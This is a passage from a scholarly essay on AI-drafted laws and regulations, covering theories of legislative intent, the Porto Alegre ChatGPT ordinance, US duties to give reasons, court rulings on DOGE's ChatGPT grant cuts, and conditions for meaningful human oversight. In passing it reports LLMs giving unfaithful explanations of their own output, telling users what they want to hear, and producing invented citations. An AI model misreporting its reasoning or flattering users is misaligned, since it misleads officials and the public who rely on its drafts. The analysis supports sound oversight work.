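Richard Ekins, a legal philosopher at Oxford, defended a fuller kind of legislative intent in a 2012 book. Brand's review of the book, also titled *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, explains that Ekins starts with a single prince who makes all the law. The prince considers what would be good for his people, chooses means to achieve it, and enacts the resulting plan. Ekins thinks an assembly does the same. Its members share a standing intention that any bill with enough votes should become law, and when a bill passes, its publicly available content becomes what the legislature intended. On his account, this holds even for members who voted against the bill or had no idea what was in it, so a member who later finds a clause she detests can't deny that her legislature chose it.

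Political scientists have long doubted that groups can intend anything. Kenneth Shepsle wrote that "Congress is a 'they,' not an 'it'" (quoted in The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*). Ekins replies that this shows only that nobody can add up hundreds of private intentions. People who coordinate on a plan can intend it together, as when two friends paint a house. But the friends each know roughly what the plan is, and legislators may not. Brand thinks Ekins shows that an assembly can have intentions, but doubts that they help much in hard cases. Brand finds that when Ekins works out what a legislature meant by an unclear statute, he is mostly doing good legal reasoning and then attributing it to the legislature, though probably no member reasoned that way.

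Ekins allows the legislature's plan to contain details unknown to most of its members, which matters more when an AI drafts the text. With a human-drafted bill, it is usually safe to assume that somebody, such as the drafter or the committee staff, knew those details. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a "no mind" problem, where probably nobody in the legislature considered a question. The problem usually concerns situations that lawmakers did not foresee. With an LLM, it can also arise in the words of the statute, because an LLM can write a clause containing an exception that no person has thought about. Ekins's theory could still attribute the exception to the legislature, but it would be odd to call the exception part of a reasoned choice.

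Collins and Tan would be less troubled by this. They argue that a legislature has its own point of view, shaped by its procedures and structures, which need not match what its members think individually or in common. On their account, it may be better to ask whether an AI-written exception fits the rest of what the legislature has done.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, thinks that people who look for a plan behind a statute misdescribe what assemblies do. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he emphasised that legislators disagree about justice and about what a bill is for, and may share little beyond the text in front of them. Amendments can produce a statute that nobody wanted as a whole. He compared the process to a machine that takes in votes and produces a result, and did not think this made the result less authoritative. In *The Dignity of Legislation* (1995),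 he suggested that a system in which an assembly of hundreds has the final say may need a different theory of law from one in which a single rational lawgiver issues edicts.

For Waldron, a statute's authority comes from how the assembly settles its disagreements. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's view that majority decision weighs each person's view equally and is therefore "a way of respecting persons". On this account, the drafter matters even less than she does for Raz or Ekins, and anything that distorts the members' debate is a more serious fault than anything in the draft's origins.

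### Law without an author

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, use LLMs to argue that law does not need an author's intention at all. They separate three intentions that a lawmaker may have, which they illustrate with a rulebook for a student canteen:

- *Type intention* is the intention to make a certain kind of thing, here a rulebook.
- *Token intention* is the intention to make this particular rulebook, with these words in it.
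- *Causal intention* is the intention to change how people behave, here the students.

They then consider which of these intentions remain when an LLM is involved. If a drafter uses the model for research, she remains the author, although she may lack a token intention behind any passages she takes from its output. If she only types a prompt, her type and causal intentions lie behind the result, but nobody has a token intention behind its words. If an AI system makes laws without any prompt, as the philosopher Gerald Postema has imagined, no human intention remains. Many theories of law imply that the output in the last case could not be law, and some of them also cast doubt on the second. Rabanos and Spaić find this implausible, because at least one legislature has already passed a bill that an LLM wrote, and courts will have to interpret it like any other.

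Rabanos and Spaić conclude that a text is law if a community treats it as law. Their main illustration is a tribe that finds a book of rules in the woods. The members read it, hold a meeting, and decide to live by it. Later one of them discovers that the text came from a thousand cats jumping on a thousand typewriters, and that a person had collected whatever looked sensible and bound it. He runs home shouting that the tribe has no law. Rabanos and Spaić think he is wrong, since the rules work exactly as they did the day before.

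It is hard to disagree with Rabanos and Spaić about the tribe, but their example proves less than they want it to. The cats had no intentions, but the members understood the book before they deliberately adopted it. If the members had never read the book and one of them had begun punishing people under it, the man who ran home would have had a better case. Rabanos and Spaić also argue only that LLM output *can* be law, and leave open whether anyone *should* recognise it as law, so their conclusion concerns validity more than normative legitimacy.

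The vote to adopt a bill seems to supply the intention that the draft lacks. Rabanos and Spaić discuss the Italian philosopher Francesca Poggi, who argues that legislators share an intention to take part in a procedure and accept that whatever text it produces will be law. They intend to approve the text, but they have no common intention about which rule it expresses. This intention is close to what Raz asked for, and members can have it whether a colleague or a chatbot wrote the text.

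Rabanos and Spaić could reply that this is only an intention to approve words, whereas token intention belongs to whoever composed them. But that standard would also disqualify most statutes that people write. Legislators who pass a tax bill, for example, vote on words chosen by a staff lawyer who has no power to enact it. If their vote makes the lawyer's text the legislature's own, it does the same for text written by AI.

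### An ordinance that the council didn't know was AI-written

Much of this discussion draws on a case from Porto Alegre in southern Brazil. In 2023 a city councillor, Ramiro Rosário, typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT, asking for an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Within seconds it returned a full draft with justifications, and Rosário made no substantial changes. The council, which had 35 members according to Rabanos and Spaić, passed it without knowing its origin. Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it only in late November, after it had become law. He said that if he had disclosed this earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote", and he thought it would be unfair to residents to risk losing the measure just because an AI had written it.

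On Raz's account, the councillors made the ordinance their own because they knew they were voting on a law, the text was available, and a rule about water meters is not hard to understand. Ekins would probably agree, although he would want to know whether the council had chosen the rule for reasons. Rosário chose the aim, but ChatGPT produced both the rule and its justifications. If the councillors thought about stolen meters and decided that residents shouldn't pay, they had their own reasons, wherever the wording came from. If they just accepted the justifications as Rosário's considered view, they were relying on thinking that he may never have done. For Rabanos and Spaić, the ordinance is law because the city uses it as law, but a judge who wanted to know what its author meant by a particular phrase would have nobody to ask.

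Rosário's secrecy is a bigger problem under Waldron's theory than under any of the others. By his own account, he didn't tell his colleagues how he had written the proposal because he expected them to reject it if they knew. He therefore decided for them that the way it was written shouldn't count. This is hard to reconcile with a procedure whose authority comes from respecting each member's judgement.

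A draft's origin can help council members decide how carefully to read it. Members who receive a bill from an experienced colleague may reasonably assume that he has thought about odd cases, such as a resident who removes her own meter and reports it stolen. If they knew that he had typed a 49-word prompt and accepted the result, they would have reason to check. The councillor who submitted the water-meter bill could argue that its origin was irrelevant, since the council could judge the text on its merits and no one expects a councillor to announce that an intern wrote his bill. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, are not sure that disclosure would have changed the vote. The secrecy probably did little harm with a short ordinance about water meters, but it could do much more with a long one about planning or tax.

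Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, had also used ChatGPT earlier that year to help write a bill to regulate AI models, including ChatGPT, but his bill disclosed this. It added that any errors "should not be attributed to the language model but rather to its human authors". Finegold told reporters he favoured letting people write bills with ChatGPT "as long as it's clear". A committee held a hearing on the bill in July 2023 and later folded it into another bill, on which the legislature had not voted when Rabanos and Spaić wrote their paper.

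Finegold's clause gave his colleagues the warning that Rosário withheld. It also meant they knew whom to question, although he might not have an answer. By accepting responsibility for errors, he risked mainly embarrassment and the judgement of voters. The clause also leaves unclear who the "human authors" would be once a bill passes. On all the theories above, the law would belong to the whole legislature, including members who had relied on Finegold to check it.

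### How much lawmakers write and read without AI

A fair assessment would compare AI-assisted bills with those of real legislatures, where members generally don't write the text themselves. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff who worked on legislation. Respondents said that committee staff negotiate the policy and the Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts much of the text. They also said that members were more likely to learn about a bill from a committee report or a summary than from its text.

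The survey also casts some doubt on Raz's minimal intention, which assumes that legislators and courts share conventions for reading statutes. More than half of the respondents said that drafters rarely or never use dictionaries, although judges often consult them to interpret statutes. Courts also tend to assume that every word in a statute adds meaning, whereas staff said they often repeat themselves to be safe or to please an interested group. If drafters expect courts to read a bill differently from how they do, a member who asks the drafters what her bill means may get the wrong answer.

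Other bills come from outside the legislature. Sanders and Schneier describe research which found that US state legislatures with fewer resources borrowed the most text from other states or from lobbyists' model bills. A part-time legislator with no staff needs help, and lobbyists offer it free. In 2019 an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 bills over eight years that copied model legislation almost entirely, more than 2,100 of which became law. The count relied on software that matched similar passages, so it would have missed bills that expressed a lobbyist's idea in different words.

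Members sometimes have no chance to read what they pass. *I Voted for What?* (2019) gives the example of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 2001. It was 300 pages long and amended a dozen federal statutes. It was introduced in the House on 23 October, the House passed it on the 24th and the Senate on the 25th, and the president signed it on the 26th. To understand it, members would also have had to read the statutes it changed, because amending bills often consist of instructions to replace one phrase with another. In a 2013 article with a title ending "But That's Okay", the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones concedes that members "rarely" read bills but defends them.

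Many voters object to lawmakers passing bills they haven't read, and reformers have proposed rules to make members read them. Hanah Metchis Volokh examined the idea in *A Read-the-Bill Rule for Congress* (2011). The mildest rules only guarantee members time to read. The US House now requires a bill's text to be available for 72 hours before a vote, although a majority can waive this. Other rules have someone read the text aloud. In March 2021 Senator Ron Johnson made the Senate's clerks read out a 628-page pandemic relief bill, which took them nearly eleven hours, mostly to an empty chamber. The campaign group Downsize DC wants members who vote for a bill to swear that they have read all of it or heard someone read it.

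A waiting period protects members' opportunity to study a bill, which Raz's theory depends on, and gives outsiders time to look for mistakes. Requiring members to swear that they have read the bill would add less than it seems to, because a member can read every word of an amendment to the tax code and learn almost nothing. Spending the same hour questioning a tax lawyer may leave a member with a good understanding of it. An oath would also penalise the division of labour that lets a legislature deal with more than a few subjects. It might help by making bills shorter, but members who wanted to vote for a long bill could still skim it before signing the oath.

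Sanders and Schneier expect Congress to use AI to write more intricate laws, partly because a legislature that distrusts the president wants to leave agencies less discretion. They cite a study of laws from 1993 to 2014 that found significant legislation was 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. The time it takes people to draft bills has limited how intricate they can be. If AI removes that limit, the amount of text will grow faster than anyone's ability to understand it, unless members also use AI to read the bills. They would then depend on AI both to write laws and to understand them.

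### What a human drafter adds

Replacing the drafter with an LLM can change something important even if members didn't write or read their bills before, because a drafter does more than supply words. A member who votes for a text she hasn't read is usually relying on the people who prepared it, and whether that is reasonable depends on what those people are like.

The House's drafting lawyers must by law stay impartial on policy, and the chamber is their client. A lobbyist is loyal to someone else, but the member usually knows to whom and can read the draft with suspicion. An LLM has no client or career to protect and so no loyalties, but it isn't necessarily neutral. Sanders and Schneier warn that the companies that build LLMs could steer AI-written law to benefit one group over others, much as lobbyists do now. A member who asks a chatbot for a data protection bill can't easily tell whether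 its training favours a certain kind of rule, and may not think to check.

A human drafter can also answer questions about the text. She may remember that a clause exists because two committees could not agree on a date, and that changing it would reopen the dispute. An LLM took no part in those negotiations, and the reason it gives for a clause may have nothing to do with how it produced the words. Rabanos and Spaić cite research showing that models' explanations of their own answers can be unfaithful in this way. People also invent reasons after the fact, but a lawmaker can check a drafter's account against the drafter's notes or her colleagues' memories. This difference shrinks when a lawyer has worked through the model's draft, because she can explain why she kept each clause.

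Human drafters, unlike an LLM, can also suffer consequences for bad work. A lawyer who misleads a client can lose her licence, and a lobbyist who tricks a member may find that other members and their staff stop returning his calls. But not all human drafters face such penalties. An intern who drafts a state bill has no licence to lose and will probably have left before anyone finds the mistake. When a drafter has nothing to lose, a reviewer who does can also partly make up for it.

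These features don't give a drafter the right to make law, so a legislature still has the right to adopt text written by an LLM, which lacks them. They matter because they make it reasonable for members to trust a text they have not studied. Legislators can rely on such trust more than agency officials can, because officials must give reasons for their rules.

An LLM draft that a legislative lawyer has checked clause by clause may deserve more trust than a model bill that a trade association sends the night before a hearing. The choice is less clear for a part-time legislator with no staff. If she uses a chatbot instead of a lobbyist's draft, she escapes the lobbyist's influence but loses the one person who knew what each clause was for. She would then have to work that out herself, or find someone else who could, before asking her colleagues to vote for the bill.

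## Can officials adopt reasons written by a machine?

A legislator may vote for a bill because she trusts a colleague or owes him a favour, but a US agency that issued a regulation on those grounds would breach its duty to give reasons. LLMs are good at producing text that looks like careful reasoning, so an agency can now justify a rule with reasons that none of its staff have thought through.

### What the duty to give reasons requires

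The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but courts have come to expect much more. An agency has to answer every significant comment, and the preamble explaining a major rule can run to hundreds of pages.

In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set out how judges should review such explanations. The Reagan administration had repealed a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The road safety agency reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit belts that people could detach and leave unfastened. The Court held that this did not justify abandoning airbags, since the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the Court's test, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted the evidence, or gave an explanation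 too implausible to reflect expertise. Repealing a rule has to pass the same test as making one. Courts also judge an agency only by the reasons it gave when it acted, so its lawyers cannot make up for a bad preamble by offering better reasons later.

In the *Morgan* cases, firms at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the secretary of agriculture had capped their fees without hearing or reading any of the evidence. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the firms had not received the hearing the law required: "The one who decides must hear." Subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence for the secretary, but he had to consider it. The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, after a lower court had let the firms question the secretary about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The Court said the lower court should never have allowed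 this, because courts do not examine judges about how they reached a decision and should show a cabinet secretary the same respect.

An official must consider the evidence, but the people her rule affects usually can't ask her whether she did. Courts presume that officials did their duty unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Since 1971 they have generally required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before anyone may question an official about her thinking. The presumption was more reasonable when people had to spend months on a long and careful preamble.

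### Dooling's argument against ghostwritten reasons

Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks that officials may not adopt reasons a machine wrote. In *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025) and a shorter essay, *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, she argues roughly as follows:

1. Regulators have a legal duty to reason about a rule and to put their reasons in writing.
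2. Writing is part of reasoning. Judges sometimes find that a decision they had settled on won't "write", because setting out the reasons exposes a problem.
3. An official who skips the writing can therefore easily skip the thinking.
4. Editing someone else's draft doesn't make up for this, because a busy official is tempted to accept the way the draft frames the issue.
5. So an agency that signs off on reasons from outside, including from an AI system, breaches its duty, even with a human in the loop.

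Dooling found that regulators have the strongest duty to write out their reasons. She had expected it to be judges, but they often explain themselves without being legally required to. She doesn't think cabinet secretaries must draft their own rules. In her view, a rule is the work of the whole agency, so its staff may write the reasons, but lobbyists, contractors and machines may not.

Dooling's conclusion goes further than her premises support. Writing often exposes flaws, but so does arguing with colleagues or trying to rebut a draft line by line. If those work too, leaving the writing to an LLM makes poor reasoning more likely without being a breach in itself. Dooling's point about editing is meant to rule this out, but it is a prediction about how busy people behave. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) gives that prediction some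 support by suggesting that the polish of LLM prose may lead readers to defer to it. But the prediction would not hold for a reviewer with plenty of time and a reason to be sceptical.

Law clerks are a harder case for her, because they often draft the opinions that American judges sign. Perry Dane asks in *Law Clerks* (2020) why people are so much more uneasy about this than about presidential speechwriters or congressional staff. Perhaps this is because nobody expects a president to work out his policy while writing a speech, whereas a judge is supposed to have decided for the reasons in the opinion. Still, a judge who discusses the case with her clerk, tells him what she thinks and questions his draft seems to have reasoned about it.

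A clerk who tries to write an opinion and finds that the reasoning doesn't hold up can also tell the judge. An LLM asked to defend a rule will usually produce a smooth defence whether the rule is good or bad, so the official may never learn that there was a problem. Asking it to attack the rule as well would help, but the official has to think of doing so. Agency staff, like clerks, can report such problems, which is a better reason for letting them draft than their working in the same building.

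Contractors are an intermediate case between staff and machines. US procurement rules forbid agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions, which are so bound up with the public interest that government employees must perform them. Deciding what a regulation will contain is one of these functions. Services that help an agency develop a regulation are considered only close to inherently governmental, so agencies can buy them if they supervise the work. The rules therefore separate deciding from drafting, but Dooling argues that drafting reasons is part of deciding.

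These rules probably don't stop an official from prompting Gemini, because she hasn't handed her function to a contractor in the ordinary sense. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* asks whether an LLM would be more or less biased than a contractor, who may have other clients with an interest in the rule, and suggests that an LLM's training may favour the status quo. But an agency can at least ask a contractor's employee to explain the text she wrote, as a legislature can ask a human drafter.

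Dooling's argument is most convincing as a requirement that someone inside the agency do the reasoning, by writing or by some equally demanding method. Understanding the text is not enough, because an official could understand an LLM's reasons and recite them to a committee even if those reasons had nothing to do with why the agency chose the rule.

### Meeting every requirement without deliberating

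In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, start from existing case law and reach a less strict conclusion. They argue that an agency relying on an LLM must justify that choice and explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output, and why it considers the results reliable. Courts already expect this of agencies that use mathematical models.

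The comparison fits an LLM that counts how many commenters raised an objection, because the count, like the output of an air pollution model, is a fact that the rule depends on. It fits less well when an LLM only rewords a paragraph. That use adds no facts and is closer to using a word processor, which agencies aren't expected to justify.

Ascher and Lewis also think that officials must deliberate about the problem themselves. The US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations, with 12 minutes of human review for an AI-generated proposal. Ascher and Lewis say that an agency working this way would abdicate its duty. They add that agencies must put real human effort into considering public comments. A federal appeals court has warned that an agency may breach this duty if it relies on "severely skewed" staff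 summaries of comments, and AI summaries can be skewed too.

Their last standard is that officials must not have prejudged the rule. The law disqualifies an official only if she has an "unalterably closed mind", which Ascher and Lewis believe nobody has ever proved. They point out that even an opinionated official could change her mind, whereas a prompt can prevent an AI system from conceding anything. They present their standards as a minimum, aimed at agencies that rubber-stamp AI output, and leave open how the standards apply to more modest uses of AI.

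In *Ticking the Boxes*, Tara Aida, a former editor of the *Harvard Law Review*, imagines that the US housing department uses AI to draft a notice repealing a housing rule, analyse the comments, and write the final notice with a reply to every major comment. A person reviews each draft before publication. The process might look better than usual to the public, since the replies could be more detailed and more individual. But Aida worries that perhaps nobody at the department read even the best comments in full, or discussed whether they were right.

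Even without AI, officials can ignore public comments, and some scholars think that agencies are committed to their proposals long before the public sees them. Aida replies that an employee who has to write out a rebuttal may develop qualms while doing it, whereas an LLM will comply when a manager prompts it to "rebut and reject all critical comments." She adds that using AI to speed up government would, ironically, help preserve the APA's procedures. Critics say that these procedures take too much staff time, and this complaint weakens once AI reduces that time. The procedures would then survive, but with less benefit than they have now.

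Matthew Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, argued in *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review* (2006) that judges who can't assess a technical rule can still learn something from the effort an agency puts into defending it, because the agency would not go to such trouble for a rule it cared little about. Judges can learn much less from a defence that an LLM wrote in ten minutes.

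*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise, so that the agency can see which concerns it must address and document how it dealt with each one. The agency could also disclose how much weight it gives to different kinds of comment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses a generative AI tool to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

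A map of this kind would help an official who wants to know what the public said, especially if she can click through to the comments, but it would also help one who only wants to look informed. Aida proposes requiring agencies to disclose when they use AI for notice and comment, and perhaps to publish their prompts. Publishing the prompts would expose the instruction to reject every criticism, but it would not show how carefully anyone read the result. Aida accepts that the procedures may need to change if AI becomes better than people at deciding what some rules should say. Computer scientists might then review the code, or the agency might have to run benchmark tests.

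### An AI-drafted rule beside the real one

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, a report published by the American Enterprise Institute, Raso (2025) compared an AI-drafted rule with one that an agency had issued. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation proposed making airlines refund baggage fees when bags arrive late. It received about 29 comments, including 14 from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso gave the proposal and all the substantive comments to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and asked for a final rule. He then repeated the exercise with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from travellers' groups.

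| | Proposed rule | Actual final rule | Claude, all comments | Claude, four comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due after, domestic flights | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| Refund due after, international flights | 25 hours | 15 hours, or 30 for flights over 12 hours | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Clock starts | Passenger can leave the plane | Passenger can leave the plane | Passenger reports the bag missing | Passenger can leave the plane |
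| Clock can stop when | Bag is ready for pickup at the airport | Passenger receives the bag | Bag is ready for pickup at the airport | Passenger receives the bag, or it reaches a place she chose |

When Claude was given all the comments, every important change its draft made to the proposal favoured the airlines. When it was given two comments from each side, its draft was much closer to the real rule and stricter on long international flights. Raso concluded that the number of comments on each side may have swayed the model more than it should. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count them, and regulators' own accounts, reviewed in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), also emphasise the substance of comments. If the number of comments does sway a model, an industry could shift a draft by sending the same objection fifty times.

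The experiment is too small to establish this. Raso reports one draft for each set of comments, and an LLM can give different answers to the same request. Cutting the comments from about 29 to four also removed some of the airlines' arguments as well as repetition. The department's rule isn't the only correct answer, since a reasonable official might have given airlines more time.

Raso also found that the draft's explanations were far too cursory and that it missed some important issues. These findings are out of date, because current models can handle far more material and write at much greater length. Raso was more positive about Claude's summaries of the comments, which generally captured the major points and might keep staff from overlooking some. Better models will make a bad preamble less likely, but they won't resolve Dooling's or Aida's objections. If anything, officials have less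 reason to think about a preamble with no visible faults.

### What a challenger could prove

No court appears to have ruled yet on a regulation that AI drafted. The closest decisions, both from 2026, concern federal grants.

In 2025 DOGE staff used ChatGPT to help choose which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to cancel. They pasted in grant descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). According to Government Executive (2026), they wanted each answer in fewer than 120 characters. More than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, lost their funding. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The plaintiffs had also argued that the cuts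 were arbitrary and capricious, but she didn't list that among the grounds on which they won.

The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the court took this to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the court treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. Officials who adopt a machine's reasons can therefore be blamed for them, but it doesn't follow that they have done the reasoning the APA requires, and the court did not need to decide whether they had.

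An August ruling by Judge Christopher Cooper bears more directly on officials' duty to give reasons. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, temporarily blocked a health department policy that steered teen pregnancy prevention grants towards abstinence, finding it "likely arbitrary and capricious". According to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), the grant documents cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be invented and three others were not in the journals named. Cooper called such citations a hallmark of AI, but he did not find that the department had used it, as 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* notes. His ruling did not depend on the citations alone. He also wrote that the department had offered "no explanation or evidence" for requiring abstinence-only strategies across the board, in a passage quoted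 in The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*.

Someone challenging an AI-drafted regulation would do best to look for faults in the text, such as an invented study or an important comment the agency left unanswered. *State Farm* already covers such faults, and the challenger wouldn't need to prove where they came from.

A fluent and accurate preamble would be much harder to attack. To show that no official had thought it through, someone challenging the regulation would need prompts, drafts, or evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing it. Agencies normally leave internal drafts out of the record a court examines, and they can claim a privilege for their deliberations. McMahon had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the people involved, which challengers rarely get.

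Whether those protections should cover exchanges with a chatbot is an open question. The 1941 *Morgan* decision protects an official's mental processes, and a challenger could argue that an instruction to a machine isn't a mental process. But *Morgan* would still bar her from asking how carefully the official had read the machine's answer.

In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected as contrived the commerce secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Documents showed that he had wanted the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that rubber-stamps an LLM's reasons risks a similar finding. Such a finding would be difficult to obtain without similar documents, so a duty to disclose prompts would matter in court as well as to the public.

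British law is almost the reverse. Ministers have no general duty to give reasons for the regulations they make, but courts are more willing to ask what a minister knew. In 2005 the Court of Appeal heard a challenge by health food shops to a ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage. The shops argued that officials had left relevant evidence out of the minister's briefing. The government replied that whatever its officials knew counted as the minister's knowledge, much as an official's decision counts as the minister's under *Carltona*. The court rejected this, holding that a minister need not read everything, but someone must tell her whatever the law requires her to take into account. The challenge still failed, because the court did not think the missing details were essential.

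If a minister consults the public, she must conscientiously consider the responses. A summary by the Consult tool that left out an essential objection could therefore make a regulation unlawful, even if she read every word of the summary. The challenger would have to find the objection among the responses and show that it never reached her, but wouldn't need to prove how hard she had thought. Judges often see the briefing itself, because government departments have a duty to be candid with the court about how they reached a decision.

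## What does meaningful oversight require?

A minister can answer for a law she hasn't read if one of her officials understood it in time. A US agency also needs officials who did the reasoning themselves. A ministry therefore has to check whether its reviewers are in a position to understand and reason through a draft. Researchers who study weapons, cars and other automated systems have worked out conditions for human control, most of which apply to a draft bill with little change.

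### Control over a system that acts by itself

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments supported it, but nobody had a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, arguing that having a human in the loop isn't enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she has no information that could lead her to refuse.

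They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. From this they derive two conditions that an automated system must meet, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. One example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was actually detecting snow. Its answers were usually right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

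A drafting tool can fail in the same way. If the number of comments from airlines swayed Claude's baggage-fee rule, as Raso suspected, the model was doing something like detecting snow, even if the resulting rule was reasonable. Officials can check for this by changing the instructions and seeing which parts of the rule change. If they tell the model that the minister now cares most about passengers on long flights, the deadline for those flights should change, but the definition of "baggage" probably shouldn't.

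*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person meet both requirements. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both.

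This could easily happen in a ministry. The aide who wrote the prompts knows the model invents a definition whenever the instructions are vague, but she considers the text the minister's responsibility. The minister knows she will have to defend the text, but believes the software is more reliable than her staff. The minister can still rely on the aide, as *Carltona* allows, but only if the aide knows the minister is relying on her to find invented definitions.

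Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a minister who approves a process that gives her lawyers an hour for each bill can't later excuse a bad clause by saying they had no time to notice it.

Neither condition makes a law good or gives anyone a mandate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends, so the UAE's drafting system could meet both conditions.

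### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the reviewer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The table lists these conditions and applies them to lawmaking.

| Condition | What it means | In lawmaking | A sign that it is missing |
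|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | She can reject or rewrite the text, or delay it | Nobody can remember a reviewer stopping a draft |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about her situation, including what she could do about a problem | She has the sources and prompts, knows the subject, and has time to use them | She receives only the finished text |
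| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and follow it through | She can keep her attention on the text and act on what she finds | Her checks get shorter as the day goes on |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do what her role is for | Nobody penalises her for holding up a bill | Her promotion depends on how many drafts she clears |

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an intervention that the reviewer's workplace ignores. A lawyer who may comment on a bill only after party leaders have fixed its wording has a pseudo-option. A legislator's vote is a real option, though it can be an unattractive one, because she may have to vote down a whole budget to get rid of one bad definition.

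Lack of power may also affect how people see their own part in a decision. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. If officials react similarly, a reviewer who cannot refuse a draft may feel that its faults have little to do with her.

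Epistemic access requires a reviewer to understand the system's inputs as well as its outputs. Sterz and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's list of oversight measures omits the inputs. An LLM's inputs include the prompts, and Jordan Ascher argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that reviewers should see them because LLMs tend to tell users what they want to hear. A memo explaining why a rule is lawful is weaker evidence that the rule is lawful if the official asked "Explain why this rule is lawful" than if she asked for the best arguments on both sides. Ascher also suggests asking the model the same question more than once, since different answers would reveal uncertainty that a single answer would not.

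A reviewer's other duties can undermine her intention to review a bill well. For example, an aide who has promised to introduce a bill by the next day is a poor choice to check it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)*, which builds on the four conditions, says that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing oversight badly, but suggests that more satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

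Accountability usually helps, but Sterz and colleagues note that it can backfire. A reviewer who must file a report whenever she overrides the system may let a doubtful output through because she isn't sure she could justify the change. A ministry could reduce this risk by asking her to give reasons for approving drafts as well as for rejecting them.

Sterz and colleagues say that the conditions deliberately use vague words, such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Effectiveness comes in degrees, and different tasks need different amounts of it. They do not specify how much is enough. For a law, that should depend on what each clause does. A quick look may be enough for a clause that updates an agency's name, but not for one that creates a crime.

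### One clause under review

Suppose a minister wants fewer house fires caused by e-bike batteries, and an official asks an LLM to draft a bill. One clause reads: "A trader must not supply an e-bike battery to a consumer unless the battery is safe within the meaning of section 4." A note with the bill cites a fire service study and a court decision.

The reviewer should start with the minister's aim, which the clause doesn't state. If many of the fires come from second-hand batteries that people sell to each other, a rule for traders won't prevent them. The prompt may show that the official had narrowed the minister's aim before the model wrote anything, perhaps by asking for a ban on shops selling unsafe batteries.

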